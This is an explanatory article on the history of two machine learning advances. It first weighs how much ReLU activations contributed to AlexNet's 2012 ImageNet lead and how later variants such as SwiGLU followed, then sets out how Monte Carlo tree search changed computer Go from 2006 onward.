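The activation function is the fixed function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. Its graph can't be a straight line, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing. Until about 2010, most researchers used one of two S-shaped curves, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh):

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} \qquad \tanh(x) = \frac{e^{2x}-1}{e^{2x}+1}$$

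The sigmoid squeezes any input into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. Both curves are almost flat at the far ends, where researchers call a unit "saturated". ReLU has no upper limit:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

It is also cheaper to calculate, since it needs no exponential. What matters most for training is the slope of each function:

| Input | Slope of sigmoid | Slope of tanh | Slope of ReLU |
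|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 (by convention) |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.420 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 1 |

### Why gradients vanish

To calculate the corrections for gradient descent, the computer starts at the output and moves back through the layers. At each one it multiplies by the slope of the activation function and by the weight on the connection. For a chain with one unit per layer, the result is

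$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_0} = \prod_{l=1}^{L} w_l\, f'(z_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the output of layer $l$, $w_l$ its weight, $z_l$ the sum that enters the unit and $f'$ the slope of the activation function.

The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25. Over eight layers, the slopes multiply to at most $0.25^8$. Before we count the weights, the signal that should correct the first layer is therefore at least 65,000 times weaker than at the output, and the early layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this vanishing gradient problem as a student in 1991. An active ReLU has a slope of 1, so it passes the gradient on unchanged, however many layers there are.

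This explanation is correct but leaves out the weights. In the chain above, weights of 4 would exactly cancel the sigmoid's 0.25. But they would also push the sums away from zero, and at a sum of 3 the slope is only 0.045, so each layer would still shrink the gradient to less than a fifth of its size. The gradient in a ReLU network also depends on the weights. With weights of 0.5, eight active ReLUs reduce it to 0.004 of its original size, and with weights of 2 they multiply it by 256.

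Tanh doesn't fit the simple account neatly, because its slope at zero is 1. A tanh network with small sums passes gradients well, and people did train such networks. But tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so the layers add little. Once the sums grow large enough for the curve to matter, the slope falls.

ReLU also has a weakness, since an inactive unit passes no gradient. If a unit's sum becomes negative for every training example, its weights receive no further corrections and the unit may never recover. Researchers call such a unit "dead".

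### ReLU before 2012

The function is much older than deep learning. According to the encyclopedia article *Rectified linear unit*, Alston Householder used it in 1941 in a mathematical model of biological neurons, and Kunihiko Fukushima used it in 1969 for computer vision. Fukushima's paper, *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements*, describes a simulated layered network whose units responded to dots, line segments of a particular orientation and the ends of lines. He based the design on the visual systems of cats and monkeys and meant it as a first step towards reading handwriting. Neuroscientists also used rectified units for years before engineers adopted them, as *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023) notes.

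Pre-training was another remedy for vanishing gradients. In 2006, Hinton and others showed that deep networks learned much better if each layer first learned to represent patterns in its input without labels. Ordinary training then started from the resulting weights instead of random ones. Interest in ReLU revived while pre-training was the standard method.

In 2009, Kevin Jarrett, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Yann LeCun compared designs for object recognisers in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* Their main test was Caltech-101, which has about a hundred categories, with 30 training pictures for each. They credited the best results to combining two operations: rectification, usually by taking the absolute value of a tanh unit's output, and local contrast normalisation, which rescales each response relative to its neighbours. With both, even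 a network with random, untrained filters got almost 63% of the pictures right. Krizhevsky and his co-authors later pointed out that the main danger with so few pictures is that the network memorises them, so this benefit was different from the faster learning they saw with ReLU.

Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, came to ReLU by another route. Their networks had units that were either on or off, and the sigmoid gave the probability of being on. Such a unit can signal that a feature is present but not how strong it is. They imagined replacing it with endless copies that share the same weights but have higher and higher thresholds, so that a stronger input switches on more of them. The expected number of active copies is

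$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \sigma(x - i + \tfrac12) \approx \ln(1 + e^x)$$

The curve on the right, now known as softplus, is a smooth version of $\max(0,x)$. A single ReLU with random noise can therefore replace the whole group.

They tested the idea on NORB, a set of photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds. In networks with two hidden layers, ReLU lowered the error from 23.6% to 17.6% without pre-training and from 18.8% to 15.2% with it. But an earlier convolutional network with ordinary units had already reached 7.2%. It used sharper images and a structure designed for pictures, and these made a bigger difference than the type of unit.

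A year later, *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) compared ReLU with tanh on NORB and three other image datasets. The table gives the test error in per cent.

| Image set | Tanh | ReLU | Tanh, pre-trained | ReLU, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.57 | 1.43 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 52.62 | 50.86 | 50.79 | 49.96 |
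| Distorted characters (NISTP) | 36.46 | 32.64 | 35.89 | 32.86 |
| Toys (NORB) | 19.29 | 16.40 | 17.66 | 16.46 |

Without pre-training, ReLU reduced the error by 3% to 15% of its previous value. It also made pre-training almost unnecessary on three of the four datasets, as long as there were enough labels. This removed a slow and complicated step from training.

At the start of training, about half of a network's ReLUs output zero for any given picture, and Glorot and colleagues had worried that these zeros would block the gradient. They therefore also tried softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that never reaches zero. On NORB, the error fell steadily from 17.68% to 16.40% as they sharpened the softplus curve towards the hard corner of ReLU. Their explanation is that the gradient only needs some active paths through the network, and that learning may be easier when it concentrates on the units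 that were on. Zeros alone were not enough, since a tanh unit with its negative half cut off gave worse results.

Krizhevsky was already using ReLU two years before AlexNet. His *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10* (2010) describes a convolutional network with ReLUs capped at 6, which he pre-trained on 1.6 million unlabelled pictures and ran on a GPU. It classified 78.9% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, against a previous best of 74.5%. This gain was respectable but much smaller than AlexNet's, even though the network already combined ReLU, convolution and a GPU. However, it had only two layers of features and a small set of labelled pictures.

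### What the AlexNet experiments measured

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012; reprinted 2017) describes a network with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. Training took 90 passes through the 1.2 million photographs and lasted five to six days on two GPUs.

A network of this size could easily memorise its training examples. To prevent this, the team cut random patches out of each photograph and mirrored them, which gave 2,048 variants of every picture. They also varied the colours and used dropout, a new technique that switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others. Removing either the patches or dropout made the network memorise far too much.

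Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton tested ReLU in a smaller experiment. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with ReLU and once with tanh, and chose the best learning rate for each. The ReLU version reached a training error of 25% six times faster. They reported that the speedup varies with the architecture, but that ReLU networks consistently learned several times faster than networks with saturating activations such as tanh. This is a compute-equivalent gain of about six, for one training error on one small task. The experiment doesn't show which version would have had the lower test error if both had been fully trained.

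For most other components, they did measure the effect on ImageNet:

| Change | Effect on error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| More filters, spread over two GPUs instead of one | −1.2 |
| Normalising each response against those of nearby filters | −1.2 |
| Overlapping regions when condensing the image | −0.3 |
| Averaging the predictions for ten patches of each photograph | −1.3 |
| Averaging five networks instead of using one | −1.8 |
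| Adding two networks pre-trained on 15 million photographs | −1.1 |
| ReLU instead of tanh | not measured |

The famous 15.3% thus belongs to a group of seven networks, two of which had seen extra data. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%, so averaging and extra data account for 2.9 of the 10.9 points between the winner and the runner-up. (The runner-up also averaged several classifiers.)

Krizhevsky and colleagues estimated that ReLU was the most important of four features of the architecture, ahead of the use of two GPUs, the normalisation and the overlapping regions. They did not rank dropout, the random patches or the dataset. In the 2017 epilogue they called the labelled dataset the "essential missing ingredient", and they blamed the disappointments of the 1980s on too little data and far too little computation.

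LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks in the 1980s, emphasized the hardware. In a 2013 email that Grace reproduces, he described AlexNet as his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, and attributed its success to a "ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs". The AlexNet team could train a model in about a week on one machine, and it spent eight months trying tricks and settings. LeCun had an obvious interest in stressing continuity with his own work, but he was right that many of the parts were old.

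His point about the eight months also shows why the effects of the GPU code and ReLU are hard to separate. At one week per run, one machine can complete about 35 full-sized runs in eight months. If tanh had made each run six times as long, it could have completed about six. The team would have had to run far fewer experiments or use a smaller network. Krizhevsky and colleagues similarly say that they could not have experimented with such large networks using traditional units.

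Networks without ReLU were also making large gains on GPUs in the same period. In early 2012, Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported an 11.2% error rate on CIFAR-10 using a group of deep convolutional networks with tanh units. The Toronto team's ReLU network had an 11% error rate on the same benchmark. On small images, then, several tanh networks together could still compete with a ReLU network.

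Speech recognition provides similar evidence, because deep networks with sigmoid units had already brought substantial improvements before researchers began to replace the sigmoids with ReLU. In *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing*, Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues (2013) found that ReLU made training faster and simpler and improved results on new speech. In *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013) measured a gain of about two percentage points on 300 hours of telephone conversations.

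### Replacing ReLU in an AlexNet-style network

The missing ImageNet comparison came four years later, in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016) took CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, and changed one component at a time. To run so many experiments, they shrank the photographs to 128 pixels across, which let them train a network in a day. They reported the share of photographs for which the network's first guess was right. The second column of results adds batch normalisation, a 2015 technique explained below.

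| Activation function | Accuracy alone (%) | With batch normalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 38.4 |
| Sigmoid | did not train | 47.5 |
| Tanh | 40.1 | 44.8 |
| ReLU | 47.1 | 49.9 |
| PReLU (a later variant) | 48.5 | 50.3 |
| ELU (a later variant) | 48.8 | 49.8 |

Tanh was barely better than no activation function at all. A stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, but the network without an activation function was still nonlinear because it had three max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. Replacing tanh with ReLU raised accuracy by 7 points.

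On the test photographs from the 2010 contest, AlexNet's first guess was wrong 37.5% of the time, 8.2 points less than the 45.7% for the best earlier method. If using tanh had raised AlexNet's error rate by the same 7 points, it would have beaten that method by only about one point. By this reckoning, ReLU accounts for 85% of the leap.

By the same calculation, other ingredients also account for most of the leap. When Mishkin and colleagues kept ReLU but trained on 400,000 photographs instead of 1.2 million, accuracy fell by 7.8 points, or 95% of the leap. Halving the number of filters in each layer lowered it by 5.5 points, or 67%. Together with ReLU's share, these add up to well over 200%, because each experiment removes one ingredient while keeping the others. AlexNet needed ReLU, a large dataset and a large network together. Losing any one of them would have wiped out most of its lead,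 so no single percentage for ReLU can be correct.

The size of the ReLU effect is also uncertain. Mishkin and colleagues used the same learning rates and number of steps for every activation function, which may have been unfair to tanh, since it learns more slowly. But they also set the starting weights by a new method that keeps the signal's strength steady from layer to layer, which probably made tanh perform better than it could have in 2012.

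### What could have taken ReLU's place?

With 400,000 photographs, the ReLU network got 39.3% right, almost as high a share as the tanh network got with 1.2 million. Switching to ReLU therefore helped nearly as much as tripling the labelled data. ImageNet had taken years to put together, so in 2012 collecting that much more data would have been a slow alternative.

Another alternative was a function similar to ReLU. Every close variant in the experiment scored between 46.9% and 48.8%, including a smooth one and versions with a nonzero slope for negative inputs. The exact formula mattered little, as long as the function didn't flatten out for large positive inputs. Softplus had been available since 2001, and Jarrett's team had tried several forms of rectification in 2009. If Nair and Hinton had never written their paper, someone could easily have built AlexNet with one of these functions.

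Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, is the most informative substitute for ReLU because it lets deep networks train with sigmoids. For each unit, the program calculates the mean and standard deviation of its values over the current batch of training examples. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and the network can then learn a new scale and offset. When a sigmoid's inputs have a standard deviation of 1, it shrinks the differences between them to about a fifth. Dividing by the small standard deviation of the outputs enlarges those differences again, and it enlarges the gradient by the same factor during backpropagation.

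With batch normalisation, the sigmoid network went from not training at all to 47.5% accuracy, slightly better than ReLU without it. Ioffe and Szegedy had seen the same effect in a much deeper sigmoid network, which reached 69.8% on ImageNet with batch normalisation but never did better than random guessing without it. When Mishkin and colleagues used batch normalisation with both functions, ReLU still beat the sigmoid by 2.4 points, so the benefits of ReLU and batch normalisation overlap only partly.

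Together these results suggest that ReLU affected when the leap happened more than whether it would happen. A tanh network without any rectification would probably have won by a small margin in 2012 or not at all, and progress would have had to wait for larger datasets, faster GPUs or batch normalisation. Batch normalisation arrived within three years, although researchers might have taken longer to invent it if they had not been working on deep ReLU networks.

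### How far ahead of the trend was AlexNet?

The AI Impacts figures for AlexNet all fall short of a ten-year discontinuity, but they rely on a trend based on only one earlier change, the drop in the winning error from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. A slightly different result in either year would change these figures a lot. The table below repeats the calculation with two other baselines.

| Baseline | Error | Logarithm of error | 1 / error |
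|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners of 2010 and 2011 (AI Impacts) | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Best results on the 2010 test photographs | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| Other methods, from the 2010 winner to the 2012 runner-up | 10 years | 13 years | 17 years |

The middle row has the advantage that every method was tested on the same photographs. The lowest error rate on them was 28.2% in 2010, 25.7% in 2011 and 17.0% with a single AlexNet. The bottom row shows how long the rival methods would have needed to get from the runner-up's 26.2% to the 16.4% that AI Impacts used for AlexNet. Those methods had improved by only two points in two years, so the estimated time is much longer, at more than ten years on two of the three scales.

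The bottom row probably overstates the leap. A single AlexNet had an error of 17.0% on the 2010 photographs and 18.2% on the 2012 ones, which suggests that the later set was harder and that the rivals had improved more than their scores showed. AI Impacts' lower figures are more believable, but two years of data can't rule out a discontinuity of ten years. AlexNet also cut the error from 60.9% to 40.9% on a version of ImageNet with more than 10,000 categories, so its lead was not a fluke of one contest.

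AlexNet looks more like the first year of a much faster trend than an isolated jump followed by slow refinement, which is the usual picture. The winning error fell by 9% of its value between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet's five networks cut it by 36% the following year. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, better hardware, more layers and many technical advances had reduced the error of deep networks by a further factor of three by 2015, or about 31% a year. The compute needed to match AlexNet also fell quickly. Part of the later speed came from the number of people working on deep networks, since almost every computer-vision group had switched to them within a year or two.

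### From leaky ReLU to SwiGLU

Researchers kept trying to improve on ReLU, but the gains were small. The table shows the main variants, where $a$ is a number the network learns and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

| Function | Value for input $x$ | Compared with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU (2013) | $\max(x,\ 0.01x)$ | about the same in speech recognition |
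| PReLU (2015) | $x$ if positive, otherwise $ax$ | +1.4 points on ImageNet, +0.4 with batch normalisation |
| ELU (2015) | $x$ if positive, otherwise $e^x - 1$ | +1.7 points on ImageNet, −0.1 with batch normalisation |
| GELU (2016) | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | error of 7.9% instead of 8.2% on CIFAR-10 |
| SwiGLU (2020) | product of two weighted sums, one of them passed through a smooth curve | about 4% lower perplexity in a language model |

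Leaky ReLU deals with dead units by giving negative inputs a small slope, so some gradient always gets through. It made almost no difference in the speech experiments by Maas and colleagues, which suggests that dead units were not a serious problem there.

ELU addresses a different weakness. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a layer's average output is above zero, which adds a constant offset to the next layer's input. In *Fast and Accurate Deep Network Learning by Exponential Linear Units (ELUs)*, Clevert, Unterthiner and Hochreiter (2015) showed mathematically that moving the average towards zero brings ordinary gradient descent closer to a method that learns in fewer steps but needs more computation for each one. Batch normalisation also centres the values, and in Mishkin's experiments it removed ELU's advantage completely.

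A change to the starting weights had a larger effect than any of these formulas. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft worked out in 2015 how large the weights of a ReLU network should be. Suppose that the sums entering a layer are spread evenly around zero. ReLU then discards half of them, and the average square of what remains is half the variance of the sums. If each unit in the next layer has $n$ inputs, the variance from one layer to the next changes by the factor

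$$\tfrac12\, n\, \text{Var}(w)$$

To keep the signal at a constant strength, the weights therefore need a variance of $2/n$. An older rule, designed for tanh, gives about $1/n$, which halves the signal's variance at every layer and leaves about a billionth of it after 30 layers. He's team found that the two rules gave almost the same accuracy in a shallower network, but that a 30-layer network learned nothing with the older rule and trained successfully with the new one.

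The next changes came with language models. The original Transformer of 2017 used ReLU between the two weight matrices of each feed-forward block, the part of the network that processes each word separately. BERT and the first GPT model switched to GELU, a smooth curve that dips slightly below zero. Noam Shazeer of Google then proposed SwiGLU in 2020. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, write the block as

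$$\text{FFN}(\mathbf{x}) = \big(\mathbf{x}W_{\text{up}} \odot \text{SiLU}(\mathbf{x}W_{\text{gate}})\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

where $\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$ and $\odot$ multiplies two lists of numbers item by item. Each intermediate value is now the product of two weighted sums, one of which works like a gate that lets the other through or holds it back.

Shazeer compared the options in a language model, keeping the number of weights and the amount of computation the same, and scored each by the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts missing words better. At the end of training, ReLU scored 1.677, GELU did no better at 1.679, and SwiGLU scored 1.636. A gated version that kept ReLU as its curve scored 1.645, so the gate accounts for almost four-fifths of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU and the change of curve for the rest. Shazeer did not explain why the gated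 versions work better.

SwiGLU is now the most common choice in large language models, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. Its main drawback is that its output can grow with the square of the input. *PowLU* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these extreme values make training unstable, especially when developers store numbers in only eight bits to save computation. The proposed replacement, PowLU, is almost linear for very large inputs. In small models with up to 368 million active weights, it performed almost exactly as well as SwiGLU. In a model with 7.9 billion weights, it did better on 14 of 17 benchmarks and averaged about 1.2 points higher across all 17, and training was more stable.

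ReLU's zeros have since become useful for speeding up text generation in large models, a benefit that played no part in 2012. If a unit outputs exactly zero, the computer can skip every multiplication that uses its output. SwiGLU produces many values close to zero but few exact zeros, so some researchers have converted finished models back to ReLU-like functions and retrained them. Liu and colleagues avoid the retraining by quickly estimating which intermediate values will be small and calculating only the others. By skipping 70% of the work in the feed-forward blocks, they made text generation up to 1.99 times as fast.

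## What did Monte Carlo tree search change in computer Go?

Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, replaced the core of a Go program. Older programs scored positions with rules written by experts. The new ones scored a position by playing the game out from it thousands of times with largely random moves and counting how often each side won. They overtook every older program on the small 9×9 board within about a year. Their progress on the full 19×19 board looks less sudden, since they took until 2012 to rise from middling to strong amateur level.

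### Why chess search failed

Two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, after White receives a few bonus points for moving second.

Game-tree search worked well in chess, but Go has many more moves to search. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012) puts the number of possible moves per turn at about 200 in Go and 37 in chess. Looking four moves ahead therefore means about 1.9 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Chess programs skip many lines that can't affect the decision, but doing the same in Go still left too many positions to search.

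The more serious problem was the lack of a fast way to score the positions where the search stops. Coulom (2006) pointed out in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that chess methods failed even in 9×9 Go, which has fewer positions than chess and about as many moves per turn. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a reasonable first estimate. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, call such simple counts nearly worthless in Go, where the effect of a stone may not show until 50 or 100 moves later. A chess program can also keep searching until no captures are pending before it scores a position, but most Go positions never become that quiet.

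Programmers therefore broke the game into parts. GNU Go, a free program that became the standard opponent for testing, had separate modules for openings, invasions, capturing races and endgames. It compared the board with a library of patterns, ran small searches to see which groups could be captured or saved, and used the results to estimate the benefit of each move. The Many Faces of Go, a commercial rival, worked similarly but also ran a shallow search of the whole board. The pattern libraries held thousands of handmade entries and could take an expert years to write. According to Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), GNU Go's main fault was its all-or-nothing judgments. It wasted moves on groups that were already 99.9% safe because they did not yet meet its strict definition of safety.

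### Ranks and handicap stones

Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. A difference of one rank is worth one handicap stone, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. A 3-kyu player would take four stones against a 2-dan player. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller gaps in strength between ranks.

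Handicap games can measure programs that are far too weak for an even game. Until 2000, the winner of the annual Ing Cup for Go programs played three young people, often student professionals, at a fixed handicap. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, report that the program Goliath won with 17 stones in 1991 and HandTalk with 11 in 1997. When the contest ended, no program had won with nine, the largest handicap in regular use. Single games are poor evidence, though. Müller notes in *Computer Go Game Records* that HandTalk also lost to a 1-dan professional in 1997, despite a 25-stone handicap.

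### From random playouts to a search tree

In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote Gobble, a program with almost no knowledge of Go. It played many random games, called playouts, from the current position to the end and preferred the moves with the best average results. Although Go depends on exact tactics, random playouts can distinguish positions where most continuations win from those where only a few do.

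Gobble played at about 25 kyu, close to beginner level. Coulom writes in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that the idea was "not considered seriously" until several researchers in Paris took it up around 2000. One of them, Bruno Bouzy, combined playouts with handmade patterns in Indigo, which won a bronze medal on the full board at the 2004 Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game-playing programs.

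Plain averaging of random playouts can overrate a move. Suppose a move wins against nine of the opponent's ten replies and loses to the tenth. Random playouts give it a value of about 0.9, but a good opponent will find the tenth reply. Running more playouts only makes the 0.9 estimate more precise. To correct it, the program has to identify the strong reply and give it more weight.

In 2006, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone stored the first few moves of its playouts as a tree and sent more playouts through the moves that had done well so far, for both players. Bouzy had already tried combining a tree with playouts, but his method permanently cut off moves that looked bad, sometimes by mistake. Crazy Stone gave such moves fewer playouts but never excluded them.

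Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a simpler rule in the same year, called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). They took it from the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide his coins between trying them out and playing the best one so far. With UCT, the program repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. **Selection.** Start at the current position and go down the tree, choosing the move with the highest score at each position.
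2. **Expansion.** On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. **Playout.** Finish the game from there with fast, partly random moves.
4. **Back-up.** Add the result to the win and visit counts of every position in the tree that the game passed through.

It then plays a move chosen from these statistics, commonly the one with the most visits. The score in the selection step is

$$\text{win rate} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

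where $N$ is the number of visits to the position, $n$ the number of times the program has tried the move there, and $c$ a constant that the programmer chooses. The win rate is that of the player whose turn it is. The second term is a bonus for moves with few visits, whose win rates are still uncertain. The table works through a position with 100 visits and three moves.

| Move | Visits | Win rate | $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$ | Score with $c = 1$ | Score with $c = 0.5$ |
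|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.6 | 0.277 | 0.877 | **0.739** |
| B | 30 | 0.5 | 0.392 | 0.892 | 0.696 |
| C | 10 | 0.3 | 0.679 | **0.979** | 0.639 |

With $c = 1$, the program tries move C, although C has won only three of its ten playouts. If C loses its next two playouts, its score drops to 0.871 and the program tries B next. With $c = 0.5$, the program stays with A.

Because visits concentrate on the best moves, the average result at each position gradually becomes a useful estimate of the position's value. In the table, the average over all 100 playouts is 0.54, but it approaches A's win rate of 0.6 as A's share of the visits grows. A's win rate is the relevant value if the player will choose A. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with unlimited playouts the values converge to those of perfect play.

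With few playouts, the average result is also more reliable than the value of the best-looking move, which often looks best only because its playouts were lucky. Coulom compared both with a search twice as long. After 128 playouts, the average was 3 points of territory too low and the best-looking move's value was 37 points too high. After 262,000 playouts, both were within a point.

### The gain on the 9×9 board

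Crazy Stone was not immediately stronger than the older programs. In Coulom's test matches on the 9×9 board, it won 25% of its games against GNU Go with four minutes per game, 32% with eight and 36% with 16. It still won the 9×9 gold medal at the 2006 Olympiad with 17 points out of 20. Game AI Forum's *Crazy Stone* records a score of 2 out of 10 on the full board at the same event.

A French team then built MoGo around UCT. Its playouts followed a few simple rules: save stones that are about to be captured, play next to the last move if the position there matches one of a few small patterns, capture stones if possible, and otherwise play at random. The table gives approximate 9×9 ratings that Gelly and Silver collected from the Computer Go Server (CGOS), where programs play each other continuously. The server fixes GNU Go's Elo rating at 1800.

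| Year | Program | Main method | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Indigo | Patterns and playouts | 1400 |
| 2006 | GNU Go, The Many Faces of Go | Patterns and local searches | 1800 |
| 2006 | NeuroGo | Learned scoring of positions | 1850 |
| 2007 | RLGO | Scoring relearned at every move from simulated games | 2100 |
| 2007 | MoGo, Crazy Stone | Monte Carlo tree search | 2500 |
| 2009 | Fuego | Monte Carlo tree search | 2700 |
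| 2010 | Zen, The Many Faces of Go | Monte Carlo tree search | 2700 |

The best rating on the small board rose by 650 points in about a year, which corresponds to an expected score of 98% against the previous leader. The next 200 points took two years. These ratings don't go back far enough to show the earlier trend, so the size of the jump in years depends on the rate of progress we assume for that period. At 50 points a year, the long-run rate for chess programs, 650 points equal 13 years of progress, and the discontinuity is 12 years because the gain took about one year. At 100 points a year, the rate from 2007 to 2009, the discontinuity is 5.5 years, so the change was a jump at either rate.

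RLGO reached 2100 points without Monte Carlo tree search, so part of this gain probably didn't require it. RLGO also simulated games from the current position, but used them to adjust a scoring function.

Programs also improved quickly against human players. MoGo beat a professional in a fast 9×9 game in 2007, and Fuego beat the 9-dan professional Zhou Junxun in an even game in 2009. But programs were still not clearly better than the best humans. In November 2012, Zen lost six games in a row to three professionals.

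### How much came from the idea of 2006?

MoGo's most important addition was rapid action value estimation (RAVE), which revives an idea from Gobble. In Go, a good point is often good whether a player takes it now or ten moves later. RAVE therefore credits a move with the result of every playout in which the same player made it at any later time. In Gelly and Silver's illustration, Black lost both games that started with move *a* and won two of the three that started with *b*, so the ordinary win rate favours *b*. But among the games that count for RAVE, Black won three of the five in which *a* was played at some point and two of the five for *b*, so RAVE favours *a*.

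RAVE collects evidence much faster than ordinary counting, but the evidence is less reliable. MoGo used a weighted average of the two, in which RAVE had the weight

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{k}{3N + k}}$$

With $k = 1000$, the weight is 0.88 after 100 visits to the position, 0.5 after 1,000 and 0.18 after 10,000. RAVE fails when a move works only if it is played immediately. Couëtoux and colleagues show a position in which Fuego missed the only winning move for this reason.

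Gelly and Silver measured MoGo's improvements in 9×9 games against GNU Go. The last column converts the win rates into Elo differences.

| Version of MoGo | Games won | Elo difference from GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| UCT, 3,000 playouts per move | 24% | −200 |
| With RAVE | 60% | +70 |
| With learned starting values for new positions | 69% | +139 |
| With 10 minutes per game (20,000 to 300,000 playouts per move) | 92% | +424 |
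| With a better formula for $\beta$ and further tuning | 97% | +604 |

With 3,000 playouts, UCT lost three games out of four, even with MoGo's improved playout rules. RAVE accounts for about a third of the 800 points between the top and bottom rows, and the extra playouts account for slightly more. The shares might have differed if the team had added the parts in another order, but the jump in 2006 and 2007 came from a new kind of search together with several refinements and a lot of compute.

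The selection formula may have mattered less than its fame suggests. UCT was much better than always choosing the move with the highest win rate, but once MoGo had RAVE, the best value of $c$ was zero. RAVE keeps updating its estimates for moves the program hasn't tried directly, which reduces the need for an exploration bonus. Couëtoux and colleagues consider the playout rules and the Go knowledge in the tree much more important than the formula.

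The table also suggests why playouts had so little success in 1993. If processors doubled in speed every 18 months, they were about 400 times as fast by 2006. In the time that MoGo needed for 20,000 to 300,000 playouts, a computer from 1993 would have run between 50 and 750. Even if Brügmann had added a tree, his program would probably have been weak, although its rivals were weaker then too. Monte Carlo tree search needs many playouts, so it became useful when ordinary computers were fast enough to run them.

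### The gain on the full board

Coulom himself doubted in 2006 that searching the whole board this way was reasonable on 19×19. A year later, MoGo won the 19×19 tournament at the Olympiad, and programs using Monte Carlo tree search won every later one up to 2013.

The best long record of Go programs' strength comes from the Kiseido Go Server (KGS), a website where programs earn ranks in games against people. Before 2006, the strongest programs there held 6 kyu, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*. MoGo reached 2 kyu in 2007. Zen, by a Japanese programmer known as Yamato, was the first to keep a dan rank. It had reached 3 dan according to a forum thread from August 2010, *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, and was at 5 dan less than a year later, according to another thread, *Computers reach 5d on KGS*. It reached 6 dan in March 2012, playing at 15 seconds per move.

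Handicap games against professionals show similar progress. The table lists wins that set or equalled the record for the smallest handicap.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 stones |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 8 stones |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 stones |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | 6 stones |
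| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 5 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 stones |

The list, from Couëtoux and colleagues, leaves out defeats, and *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* gives Zen's handicap in 2010 as six stones. The opponents also varied in strength. In 2012, Zen beat Takemiya by 20 points with four stones, but according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, it is unclear how seriously professionals took these exhibition games. That year Fuego beat a 6-dan amateur with only two stones, then lost heavily to Zhou Junxun with six, according to Fuego's *Exhibition Games*.

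### A jump or a steeper slope?

Grace found that Go programs improved by about one stone per year on average over three decades. Her data show no clear break when Monte Carlo tree search arrived. Progress had always been uneven. The Ing Cup record once fell from a 17-stone handicap to 13 in a single year, and another time stayed the same for three years, partly because the handicap went down in steps of two. Zen's rise on KGS, at close to one dan per year, was no faster than her long-run average.

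But her early data can't settle the question. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that figures from before KGS are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments, so they had no proper ratings. Much of the early curve is based on informed guesses, and a straight line through them can easily hide a change of a few stones.

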